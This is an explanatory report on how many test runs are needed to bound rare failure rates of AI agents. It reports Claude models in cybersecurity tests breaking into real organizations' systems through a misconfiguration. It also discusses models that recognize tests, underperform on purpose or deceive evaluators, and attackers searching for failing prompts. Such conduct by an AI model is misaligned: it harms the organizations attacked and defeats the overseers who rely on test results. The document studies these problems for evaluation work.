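The evaluator has to choose the design before the test. Suppose she plans 2,995 runs with no failures allowed, but extends the test to 4,740 runs if she sees one failure, and passes the agent if it doesn't fail again. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1% would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, and further extensions would raise that probability.

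### What clean safety tests can exclude

Developers red-team models by trying to provoke harmful behavior. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* compares the sizes of eight public test suites with the number of clean results needed to exclude various harm rates. It gives the sizes of the five suites below. The last two columns show the chance that a model with the stated harm rate would produce no harmful responses, assuming independent prompts.

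| Suite | Prompts | 95% limit after a clean result | Clean by luck at 1% | Clean by luck at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 1.19% | 8.1% | 77.9% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 0.95% | 4.3% | 73.1% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 0.75% | 1.8% | 67.0% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.57% | 0.5% | 59.4% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | 0.14% | almost 0% | 12.2% |

Seven of the eight suites are large enough to exclude a harm rate of 1%, but none can exclude 0.1%. This compares only their size, because the suites measure different things. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless requests used to check whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

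A clean result is also weak evidence that a developer has made a model safer. Suppose the model's harm rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%. The probability of a clean result on AdvBench is 59% at the higher rate and 77% at the lower rate. Someone who began with even odds should lower the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to about 44%. One harmful response in 520 would be stronger evidence, but for the higher rate. If the two rates were instead 1% and 0.5%, a clean result would be stronger evidence than a single harmful response, because a model with a 1% harm rate would very rarely produce a clean result.

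These calculations depend on what counts as one run. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts had led Claude 2 to give a response judged more harmful than a refusal. That gives a two-sided 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. But Claude 2 had answered each prompt five times, and Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. The failure rate per response, which matters more to users, is therefore unknown. In a preliminary review of nine documents from leading developers, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* found only one harm rate with an exact count of both failures and trials.

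Even an exact count applies only to the kind of prompts tested. The average textual similarity among prompts in the AdvBench and HarmBench suites was 0.18, but between those prompts and 9,089 real user queries it was only 0.06. The suites might resemble real attacks more closely than they resemble ordinary use, but there is no large public collection of real attacks to check this against.

### An exam that unsafe programs often pass

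In *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2026), AI coding agents wrote programs for a simulated two-armed robot. To pass the final exam, a program had to complete its task in at least 95 of 100 new table layouts without a safety abort, such as for pushing an object out of the work area or dropping it below the table.

A program that aborts in 1% of runs has a 37% chance of completing 100 layouts without aborting. At a rate of 2% the chance is 13%, and at 3% it is 5%. Observing no aborts in 100 layouts therefore rules out only abort rates above about 3.0% with 95% confidence, or above 3.6% using the upper end of the two-sided interval that Bai and colleagues report.

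The exam can also reject a good program. Bai and colleagues took four programs that had failed only because of aborts and ran each on 300 more layouts. One had aborted once in the exam and did not abort again, so it was probably unlucky. Another had aborted twice in the exam and aborted 11 more times, so rejecting it was correct. A third aborted once in the exam's 100 runs and three times in the 300 new ones. If a program aborts in about 1% of runs, whether it passes a 100-run exam that allows no aborts is largely a matter of chance.

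### Three incidents in 141,006 runs

In July 2026, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 cybersecurity test runs in which its Claude models might have been able to reach the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in which models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. Claude was told to break into fictional targets and that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

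Three failures in 141,006 independent runs would give a failure rate of about 2.1 per 100,000, with a 95% upper limit of 5.5. But the three incidents involved six runs, because four runs of one exercise attacked the same company. Counting runs instead of incidents raises the upper limit to 8.4 per 100,000.

Neither limit is reliable, because the runs were not independent. The four runs that attacked the same company used the same model and the same exercise, whose fictional target shared its name with a real website. The same outside partner had built all the environments where incidents occurred. Shared causes like these can make a clean test far less informative than the same number of independent runs. Suppose an evaluator completes 3,000 clean runs, 100 in each of 30 environments, and a faulty environment would make all its runs fail. She then has only 30 independent results, and the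 95% limit on the share of faulty environments is 9.5%. If she treated all 3,000 runs as independent, she would calculate a limit of 0.1%.

The count was also incomplete. In a September follow-up, Anthropic reported that its first search had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which contained a fourth incident and brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar severity. Dividing seven by 481 million would understate the failure rate in cybersecurity tests, because the collection includes many training runs and tests unrelated to cybersecurity, in which this kind of incident was much less likely.

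The incidents seem to have been rare mainly because the circumstances that led to them were rare. When Anthropic recreated a misconfigured exercise in simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. If one run in 10,000 is misconfigured this way and the model causes harm in 80% of those runs, the overall rate is 8 per 100,000. More runs in correctly configured environments would lower the measured rate without showing what the model does in a misconfigured one. An evaluator who can identify the dangerous circumstances should test them directly and estimate separately how often they arise.

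### Failure rates too low to test

Some systems need failure rates so low that no practical test could demonstrate them. Ricky Butler and George Finelli made this argument about safety-critical software in a 1993 paper, as did Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini in another that year. A common target for flight-critical systems on airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one test system.

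Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in 2016. In 2013, the fatality rate for human drivers in the United States was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance.

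Evaluators can run software agents in parallel, so they can test for lower failure rates than carmakers can on the road. Excluding a failure rate of one in a million at 95% confidence takes about 3 million runs without a failure, which would cost $6 million at $2 each. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives 100,000 independent trials as an example of a practical ceiling. If none failed, they would exclude rates above 0.003% at the same confidence. For rarer harms, the paper recommends that developers say openly that clean tests can't establish safety, and identify the other evidence they rely on. Several methods can reduce the number of tests needed, but each adds an assumption that the testing may not verify.

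### Testing where failures are likely

Most runs in random testing use inputs that cause no trouble. Importance sampling tests risky inputs more often than they occur in use and weights the failures to compensate. If input z has probability P(z) in use and Q(z) in the test, a failure on z counts as P(z)/Q(z) of a failure. The weighted failure count divided by the number of runs is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate in use, as long as every input that can cause a failure in use has some chance of being tested.

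For example, suppose 1% of requests contain an unusual date format, and the agent fails on 10% of those and never on anything else. Its failure rate is 0.1%. In 10,000 random runs, an evaluator would expect ten failures, and her estimate would have a standard error of 32% of the true rate. If she instead drew half the runs from requests with the unusual format and half from ordinary use, she would expect 505 failures, each weighted by about 0.02, and the standard error would fall to 4% of the true rate. Random testing would need about 53 times as many runs to match that.

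*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three language models, using templates for grade-school math problems with about 100,000 variants each. A model failed a problem when the majority of its several answers was wrong. Failures were highly concentrated: in one template, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7.

To find such patterns, they first sampled all variants equally, then repeatedly shifted the sampling toward names and numbers that appeared in failed problems. In the best case, random sampling would have needed 156 times as many model calls for the same precision. The method also revealed differences that an ordinary accuracy score would hide. On one template, two models that were both more than 99.9% accurate had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%.

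If a round of sampling finds no failures, the method has no data for adjusting where to sample next. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and template with too few failures to estimate reliably. The method also requires known probabilities for all inputs, which are easy to calculate for a math template but much harder for everything users might ask of an agent.

Importance sampling gives a precise estimate for the failures it finds, but the rule of three still applies to unknown kinds of failure elsewhere. In the date example, only about 4,950 of the 10,000 runs used requests without the unusual format. Even if none of those runs failed, the evaluator could only rule out other failures at rates above about 0.06%.

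DNV, which certifies ships and industrial equipment, describes a similar method for vehicles and robots in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*. A statistical model learns the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions, and the evaluator tests more heavily where failures seem likely. She also keeps some runs from normal operation so that no single failure gets an extreme weight. In simulations of a car's cruise control and a drone, this gave tighter upper limits on the failure rate than random testing. DNV stresses that such a limit holds only if the simulator and the assumed operating conditions are realistic.

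Skilled red-teaming searches for failures even more aggressively. Suppose a campaign by expert attackers succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. A failed campaign then lowers the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates that about 4,400 clean prompts from a fixed suite would provide as much evidence if the dangerous model's harm rate were 0.1% and the acceptable model's were 0.05%. However, the 90% and 10% are invented, and measuring the 90% would require trying the campaign on models known to be dangerous. A campaign of a hundred prompts also counts as only one trial, because the attackers base each prompt on the earlier responses. It tests whether someone can provoke the harm, rather than how often the harm will occur in use.

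### Splitting a task into stages

Some tests check whether an agent can complete a long, dangerous task, such as acquiring money and computers for itself. The harmful event in these tests is the agent's success, which may be too rare to observe. Evaluators can divide the task into milestones and test each one separately, starting the agent from a prepared state. If an agent has to pass four milestones in a row and has at most a 9% chance at each, its chance of passing all four is less than 0.01%.

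In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied this method to a four-milestone task. Two Gemini models failed all ten of their unassisted attempts at every milestone. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues calculated that ten failures at each of the four milestones limit the chance of one uninterrupted success to 0.006%, with 97.5% confidence. The product of the four success rates reaches this limit when each rate is 8.8%. Forty failed attempts at the whole task would give a limit of 8.8%, and a limit of 0.006% would require about 61,000 failed attempts.

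In real use, an agent may try many times, and the risk then depends on how much progress it loses when it fails. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues counted each try at a single milestone as one attempt and asked how many attempts the agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. Given the record of 40 failures, the answer is at least 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the start, or 185 according to a computer-assisted proof. The answer drops to 10 if the agent keeps its progress after a failure, because it then needs only four successes in total, with any number of failures between them.

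The difference is much larger for long campaigns. To show that the chance of completing four milestones over a million attempts is at most 0.01%, an evaluator would need about 1,200 failed test attempts if failures erase all progress, and about 16 million if they erase none. An agent that saves its work after each step therefore needs far more testing to certify than one that has to start over.

Multiplying the stages' success rates is valid only if the agent's chance of passing each milestone, whatever happened earlier, is no higher in use than in the test. This condition can fail when the same cause affects several milestones. Suppose an agent passes every milestone in the 5% of campaigns where it finds a general trick, and passes none in the rest. If each test attempt starts afresh, the agent's success rate will be 5% at every milestone. Multiplying the rates for four milestones gives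 0.0006%, but the agent's true chance of completing the task is 5%. The method also fails if the agent can skip a milestone or find another route. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues note that the test does not check these conditions, and cite earlier work in which estimates from milestones were too low.

### Using evidence from before the test

A developer may already have reason to think that an agent is safe, for example because a simple, well-tested program blocks dangerous commands. Bayesian methods can combine such evidence with the test results. A uniform prior reduces the number of failure-free runs needed by only one. A more optimistic prior can reduce it much further, but when the tests produce few or no failures, the conclusion may depend mostly on the prior.

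Conservative Bayesian inference limits this problem by using only the part of the prior that the evaluator can defend. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, start with a single statement, that the failure rate is at or below some ambitious goal g with probability c. Many different priors fit this statement, and their method uses the one that leads to the least favorable conclusion. For a clean test, the worst prior puts probability c exactly at the goal and the rest just above the highest acceptable rate p, where a bad system is hardest to detect. After n clean runs, the probability that the failure rate is acceptable is then at least

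c(1 − g)ⁿ / (c(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − c)(1 − p)ⁿ).

For self-driving cars, Zhao and colleagues set the goal at a hundredth of the human fatality rate. An evaluator who is 90% sure in advance that the car meets this goal needs 69 million fatality-free miles to be 95% sure that it is at least as safe as human drivers, compared with RAND's 275 million. If she is 10% sure in advance, she needs 476 million. For an agent with an acceptable failure rate of 0.1% and a goal of 0.001%, the same formula gives about 750 failure-free runs if she is 90% sure in advance and 5,200 if she is 10% sure, compared with 2,995 under the zero-failure bound.

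This reduction in testing depends on the evaluator being able to justify the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at how often similar systems that passed similar checks later proved free of dangerous faults. Many conventional safety systems have such a track record, but new kinds of AI agents have had little time to build one. Also, no number of tests without failures can support a claim that the failure rate is lower than the goal, because the evaluator has stated nothing about rates below it.

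When failures occur, conservative Bayesian inference can require far more evidence than the standard method. In an example with 43 deaths, showing that a car is 20% safer than human drivers required 5 billion miles with RAND's standard method and 79 billion with the conservative one, even with the 90% prior. Zhao and colleagues think this extra caution serves public safety.

Developers update AI agents often, so evaluators must decide how much old test results count for a new version. Suppose the old version of a car has completed the 69 million miles. If the evaluator is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If she is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million, and if she is 80% sure, about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the original 69 million because her belief that the new version is no worse is weaker than her confidence that the old version met the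 goal.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to runs that may depend on each other. In its self-driving example, observing some failures can eventually allow near certainty that the failure rate is acceptable. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) extends the method to vehicles deployed in stages. At each stage, the developer calculates a conservative lower limit on the chance that the vehicles will operate without failure for a limited period, and further safe operation improves the prediction for the next stage. Predicting a short period takes much less evidence than predicting a long one. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1% has a 90% chance of completing its next 100 runs without a failure, but almost no chance of completing 10,000.

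## When a sample is large enough for a deployment decision

A handful of runs is enough to settle some deployment questions, while others can't be settled by any number of runs. A common objection to safety tests is that they are too small, and this is right when the decision depends on keeping the failure rate below a low limit, as it often does. Even if all n runs are clean, they can't exclude failure rates below about 3/n, and most tests have far fewer runs than a low limit requires. A limit of 0.1%, for instance, requires about 3,000 clean runs, twelve times the 250 in the running example.

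### What developers' zeros can support

Published safety results offer some support for the claim that tests are small. In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Singh (2026) searched documents from January 2025 to August 2026 for one reported safety outcome from each of eight developers. Singh preferred the earliest document that reported a zero or near-zero result with a count, and found such documents for three developers. The last column of the table applies the zero-failure bound to their counts, treating each attempt or challenge as an independent trial.

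| Developer and model | Reported result | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3-mini | 0 of 10 attempts at one task succeeded | 26% |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 13 hacking challenges solved | 21% |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 of 4 reverse-engineering challenges solved | 53% |

OpenAI's limit applies to its model's success rate on a single task, because all ten attempts were at that task. Anthropic counted a challenge as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeded, and Google DeepMind allowed 5 to 30 attempts depending on the challenge, so their limits apply to the share of similar challenges that their models could solve with that many attempts.

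The claims that Singh selected from Amazon, xAI, Meta and Microsoft had no denominator, meaning the number of cases tested. Microsoft reported a 0% rate of self-harm content, but 2 cases in 500 would also round to 0%. Singh found no qualifying document from Mistral among 50 news posts. One claim per developer can't show how common this omission is, and Singh notes that the same developers may give denominators elsewhere.

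A count of zero violations is also uninformative if the check never ran. *Silent Success* (2026) describes a software release gate that passed on checks it never ran. When there is nothing to examine, a rule that counts violations returns zero, and a gate that can only pass or fail records a pass. The paper recommends adding a third verdict, "unable to determine", that blocks the release, and testing the gate with a trial in which nothing runs to confirm that it blocks the release. A rule based on the upper limit already does so, because the limit after zero runs is 100%.

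### Questions that need few runs

One success proves that a model can do something. A model that succeeds half the time has a 99.9% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so ten failures are strong evidence against a reliable ability but weak evidence against a success rate of 1%. That rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying, since 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success.

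Small tests can also reject an agent that is far over the limit. An evaluator who plans 50 runs and sees even one failure can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate exceeds 0.1%, because an agent at or below that rate would fail at least once in fewer than 5% of such tests. An agent that fails 5% of the time has a 92% chance of being rejected by this test. It therefore makes sense to screen agents with a short test and reserve the long one for those that pass.

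Approving an agent takes many more runs, and repeating the same tasks may not be enough. If failures depend on the task, running each of 50 tasks 60 times without a failure rules out only failure rates above about 6%.

### Setting the tolerated rate

The tolerated failure rate depends on how often people will use the agent and how much harm each failure does. If a company expects N uses and can accept an average of K failures among them, the limit is K/N, and the evaluator needs about 3N/K runs without a failure. For example, if the agent will handle 100,000 requests a year and the company can accept at most ten deleted customer records on average, the limit is 0.01% and the evaluator needs 29,956 clean runs. If the company can accept only three, the evaluator needs about 100,000 clean runs, as many as the requests the agent will handle in the year.

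A deployer can set the highest acceptable failure rate by comparing what the agent saves with what a failure costs. Suppose the agent saves $1 per request and a failure costs $50 to repair. The agent breaks even at a failure rate of 2%, and 149 clean runs are enough to show that its rate is lower. If a failure costs $100,000, the break-even rate is 0.001%, and the test needs about 300,000 clean runs. A record of 149 clean runs could therefore be enough to deploy the agent in the first job, but it would be far too short for the second.

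For some harms, even one failure is unacceptable. To keep the chance of any failure in 100,000 uses below 1%, the failure rate has to be below about one in ten million, which would take some 30 million clean runs to show. Changing the deployment usually takes less effort. If a human reviewer stops 95% of harmful actions, the agent's own failure rate can be 20 times higher for the same harm, so the ten-record limit above would take about 1,500 clean runs instead of 29,956. The evaluator would then also need evidence that the reviewer stops 95%. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) makes a related distinction, suggesting that 90% accuracy may be adequate for agents that assist a person but inadequate for agents that act alone.

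### A decision rule and its two errors

Once the limit is set, the evaluator approves the agent if the whole interval is on the acceptable side, rejects it if the whole interval is on the other side, and otherwise reports that the test was inconclusive. In the running example, one-sided Hoeffding bounds put the battery average above 0.62 and below 0.78, each with 95% confidence. The agent would pass a requirement of 0.60 and fail one of 0.80, but the test would be inconclusive for a requirement of 0.65.

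*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes such a rule for software that reads financial documents. The software may process documents without human review only if the upper limit on its error rate does not exceed the maximum set by whoever is responsible for the workflow. A maximum of 0.1% requires 2,995 error-free results, a number the paper gives as an illustration and not as a universal sample size.

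The rule can approve an agent whose failure rate is over the limit or reject one whose rate is under it. The 5% error probability controls only the first error. With a limit of 0.1%, the test requires 2,995 runs without a failure, and it rejects an agent with a failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit, about 78% of the time.

Reducing the second error without increasing the first takes a much longer test. If the evaluator wants an agent with a 0.05% failure rate to pass about 80% of the time, she needs roughly 19,400 runs and can allow up to 12 failures. At $2 per run, that raises the cost from $6,000 to $39,000. Whether the longer test is worth the money depends on the consequences of rejecting a good agent. A company with a good alternative can accept the shorter test, but a hospital that would otherwise go without a useful tool may prefer the longer one.

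Developers whose agent fails will usually modify it and try again. If each new version has a failure rate of exactly 0.1% and a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten versions passes is 40%. Cutting each version's chance of passing to 0.5% keeps the combined chance to at most 5%, but each version then needs 5,296 clean runs.

Many decisions involve several limits, such as separate ones for data loss, privacy and fraud. The paper on financial documents warns that several 95% bounds do not add up to a joint 95% guarantee, and suggests dividing the error probability among them. An evaluator needs to do this if she wants to state that every bound is correct, but not if she only wants to approve agents that meet every limit. An agent that exceeds one limit must pass the test for that limit to be approved, and it has at most a 5% chance of doing so. Adding limits does, however,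 make good agents more likely to be rejected. An agent with ten kinds of failure, each occurring in 0.01% of runs, would have only about a 5% chance of passing all ten tests if each required 2,995 clean runs.

### Concluding that a dangerous capability is absent

When developers test a model for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer systems, they hope it fails and want to conclude that it lacks the capability. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (2026), treat this as a one-sided hypothesis test, which starts by assuming that the model succeeds at or above a threshold rate p₀. The evaluator may reject that assumption only if a model with a success rate of p₀ would be unlikely to have as few successes as the tested model. "Absent" therefore means "rarer than p₀", and the claim is testable only if the report states p₀.

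Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds their policy claims implied. An underpowered test has too few trials to be likely to support its claim, even if the claim is true. For example, ten trials can't show that a success rate is below 1%, because even zero successes would only rule out rates above 26%.

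They also propose a sequential probability ratio test, which they say needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. After each trial, the evaluator updates the ratio of the results' probability under an alternative rate to their probability under the threshold rate. With a threshold of 0.1% and an alternative of 0.01%, each clean trial multiplies the ratio by 0.9999/0.999, and each harmful success multiplies it by 0.1. If the ratio reaches 20, the evaluator concludes that the true rate is below the threshold. By Ville's inequality, if the true rate is at the threshold, the ratio has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If the ratio falls to a preset lower limit, the evaluator stops and concludes the opposite.

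With no harmful successes, the ratio reaches 20 after 3,327 trials, and each harmful success adds about 2,560 trials. A model whose true rate is 0.01% needs about 4,500 trials on average, while a fixed test that tolerates a few harmful successes and passes the same model 99% of the time takes about 7,750. But no valid rule of this kind can approve a model after fewer than 2,995 clean trials, because a model at the threshold would have more than a 5% chance of completing that few without a harmful success.

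### Mistakes by the judge

The calculations so far assume that the evaluator knows which runs failed. On large tests a language model usually does the grading, and its mistakes do not average out. If the judge catches a share Se of real failures (its sensitivity) and raises false alarms on a share FA of harmless runs, then

share of runs flagged = Se × p + FA × (1 − p).

Suppose the true failure rate is 0.1%, the judge catches 90% of failures, and its false-alarm rate is 1%. In 100,000 runs, it flags about 90 real failures and 999 harmless runs. The apparent failure rate is therefore 1.09%, eleven times the true rate. More runs would make that estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 0.1%. A rule that required 2,995 runs without a flag would reject even a perfect agent, since the judge would raise about 30 false alarms in that many runs.

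An evaluator who knew both of the judge's error rates could solve the equation for p, but the answer is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If she believed that rate was 0.9% instead of 1%, she would estimate a failure rate of 0.21%, and if she believed it was 1.1%, she would get a negative number. Measuring the false-alarm rate precisely enough takes as much work as measuring p. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) calculates how much testing a detector of AI-written text needs. To show with 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, an auditor needs 2,995 human-written documents with no false alarms, and documents that share an author may not count as independent.

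The practical solution to false alarms is to have people check every flagged run, which in the example means reading 1,089 transcripts instead of 100,000. This does not find the failures that the judge misses. If the judge catches only half of all failures, 2,995 runs without a confirmed failure exclude only failure rates above 0.2%.

Misses are harder to measure because real failures are rare. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, advises evaluators to validate automated scoring against human judgments on a representative sample. If p is 0.1%, a sample of 200 runs would probably contain no failures, so it could reveal false alarms but almost nothing about misses. The evaluator therefore also needs a collection of known failures. If the judge catches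 50 out of 50, its sensitivity is at least 94% with 95% confidence, provided that the agent's failures in use resemble those in the collection.

### When use differs from the test

A test with no failures supports a limit on the failure rate only for the kinds of tasks it covered. Suppose those tasks represent 99% of what users will ask, and the test has ruled out failure rates above 0.1% on them. If nothing is known about the other 1% of requests, the agent might fail on all of them, so its overall failure rate could be as high as 1.1%. More runs on the tested kinds of tasks could lower this limit to 1% at best. To support a limit of 0.1%, the evaluator has to know that the untested share is smaller than 0.1%, or show that the agent refuses requests outside the tested range.

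The untested share may include requests that look similar to tested ones. Researchers at Princeton University report that agents often handled real technical faults, such as a service timing out, but remained vulnerable to changes in an instruction's wording that kept its meaning. A test with one wording per task would miss this weakness. Conditions also change after the test when the developer updates the model or the layout of a website the agent uses changes.

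Some models may behave differently because they recognize a test. If a model recognizes 90% of test runs and behaves perfectly in those, it fails in testing at a tenth of the rate it fails in use. The 2,995 clean runs then rule out only failure rates in use above 1%, and if the model recognizes every test run, no number of clean runs can rule out any failure rate. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points out that if a model can deliberately underperform, every statement about its capabilities has an error that nobody can measure. The safety case the paper discusses therefore uses controls that do not depend on those measurements, such as inspecting the code the agent produces.

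Attackers create a further problem, because they choose their inputs. An agent that misbehaves on one prompt in 10,000 fails 0.01% of the time when prompts arrive at random, but it fails every time for an attacker who has found that prompt and keeps sending it. Even an attacker who only guesses at random may succeed. After n runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the rate at which n more random attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure. A developer who has tested 3,000 random prompts without a failure therefore can't rule out that an attacker with 3,000 guesses would probably succeed.

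*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the worst behavior found in an assessment as only a lower bound on the worst a model could do. It concludes that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability, and that established methods can't give high-confidence estimates of worst-case risk. A larger random sample would not remove this limitation, because it comes from the methods as well as the number of runs.

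### Shipping on offline tests alone

Companies that frequently update a product can measure how well their tests predict its performance in use. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, asks when a company may release a change based on an offline test, without an A/B test that gives the old and new versions to randomly chosen users. Schultzberg argues that the company needs to know whether past changes that improved the offline score also improved results for users, and that the usual evidence for an offline test, agreement between its judge and human graders, is the wrong evidence for this decision.

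Under the proposed rule, the company ships a change if, given its offline result, the probability that it fails to help users is at most some limit, such as 10%. The company drops the change if the probability that it would help is at most 10%, and runs an A/B test in all other cases.

Schultzberg's main example is a customer-support agent with records of 200 past changes. The changes' true offline effects have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points and explain 60% of the variation in their effects on users. Each offline test has a standard error of 1 point. If the effects follow a normal distribution, the rule is to ship a change that gains at least 2.94 points offline and reject one that loses at least 3.02. Only about a fifth of changes meet either threshold, and the rest need A/B tests.

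Halving the offline test's standard error with a larger sample lowers the shipping threshold to 2.36 points, but even an infinitely large one would lower it only to about 2.2, because the effects on users also vary for reasons that the test doesn't measure. The threshold would fall further, to 1.85 points, even with the original test if offline effects explained 90% of the variation in the effects on users.

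The company has to estimate that relationship from its records, and noise makes it look weaker than it is. In the example, the 60% would appear as 24%. Schultzberg corrects for this by subtracting the known sampling variances, but the rule can still be wrong when there are few past changes. In simulations meant to limit unhelpful changes to 5% of those shipped, the actual share exceeded the limit in 20% of cases with 100 past changes and in 6% with 400.

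Mixing different kinds of changes can make the offline test look better than it is. If offline results didn't predict user effects among prompt edits or among model replacements, but replacements did better on both measures, the combined records would still show a strong relationship. In a separate simulation, offline results explained 72% of the variation in user effects for one kind of change and only 2% for another. Under a rule based on the combined records, about a tenth of the changes of the second kind were shipped, and 10.6% of those were unhelpful, more than twice the intended 5%.

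The judge can even reverse the result. Suppose a new version raises the true share of good answers by 2 points, to 65%. The judge recognizes 90% of the old version's good answers and 95% of the bad answers from either version, but only 87% of the new version's good answers, perhaps because it tends to mark down the new style. If it recognized 90% of the good answers from both versions, it would show a gain of 1.7 points. The lower sensitivity subtracts 0.03 × 65 = 1.95 points, so the company sees a loss of 0.25 points. Testing on more tasks would make the company more confident of the loss. Having people label answers from both versions would reveal the difference in the judge's accuracy.

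Once the company starts using the rule, it stops collecting data on how shipped changes affect users. If offline gains no longer help users, the remaining A/B tests may not reveal this, because they cover only changes with middling offline results. Schultzberg therefore recommends A/B testing a random sample of the changes that would have shipped under the rule.

Schultzberg tried the method on public data from Upworthy, a media site that tested different headlines for the same article on its readers. After exclusions, the analysis covered 183 headline changes. A language model rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get, and the outcome was how many readers clicked. Both measurements were fairly precise, but the ratings explained only about 2% of the variation in clicks. The rule's shipping threshold was 134 points on a 100-point scale, so the rule shipped none of the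 changes and sent them all to A/B tests.

This shows that the rule blocks a change when the offline test predicts little. It doesn't show that offline tests are generally poor predictors, because clarity and clicks are different goals, and a headline that withholds the point may well attract more clicks. The rule also concerns average effects on users. A change can improve the average and still cause a rare disaster, which an A/B test with a few thousand users would probably miss too.

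### What official guidance asks for

Guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, leaves the sample size to the evaluator. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft of voluntary practices, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. According to the Princeton comment, the draft treats the number of trials per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and notes that high-stakes assessments may focus on best-case or worst-case behavior. NIST's February report on statistical models states that no single formula for quantifying performance fits every case, and that evaluators must choose how to describe uncertainty. In November, the agency opened another draft for comment, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

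The Princeton researchers want NIST to go further. They ask for repeated runs as a basic requirement, reports on how severe failures are, and reliability thresholds that inform deployment, as in aircraft certification. Their own studies use five runs per task. Five runs can show whether an agent is consistent, but five runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above 45% on that task. A reliability threshold for rare harms would therefore need far larger tests.

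In July, the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the International Network's guidance, which builds on the NIST draft. The guidance recommends using a power analysis to assess whether a benchmark has enough items, and balancing the number of items and trials against the budget. For a safety limit, a power analysis has to specify both the failure rate the evaluator wants to exclude and the failure rate of an agent she would want to approve, as in the 19,400-run example. The guidance does not cover tests of agents, red-teaming or the interpretation of results, although it says many of its practices also apply to agents.

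In the European Union, the main document is the safety and security chapter of the 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI). CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The International Network notes that an appendix requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A large sample alone can't ensure external validity, which means that the results carry over to real-world conditions.

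The same appendix addresses models that underperform in tests. According to the summary in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), developers must use at least state-of-the-art methods to draw out a model's abilities, minimize deception by the model during the evaluation, and match the resources of potential misusers. The code allows less advanced methods if they can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk. A test with no failures can't meet that standard by itself, because it is always compatible with some failure rate above zero. A developer who relies on such a test would have to state which failure rate it excludes and why any lower rate is acceptable for the planned number of uses.
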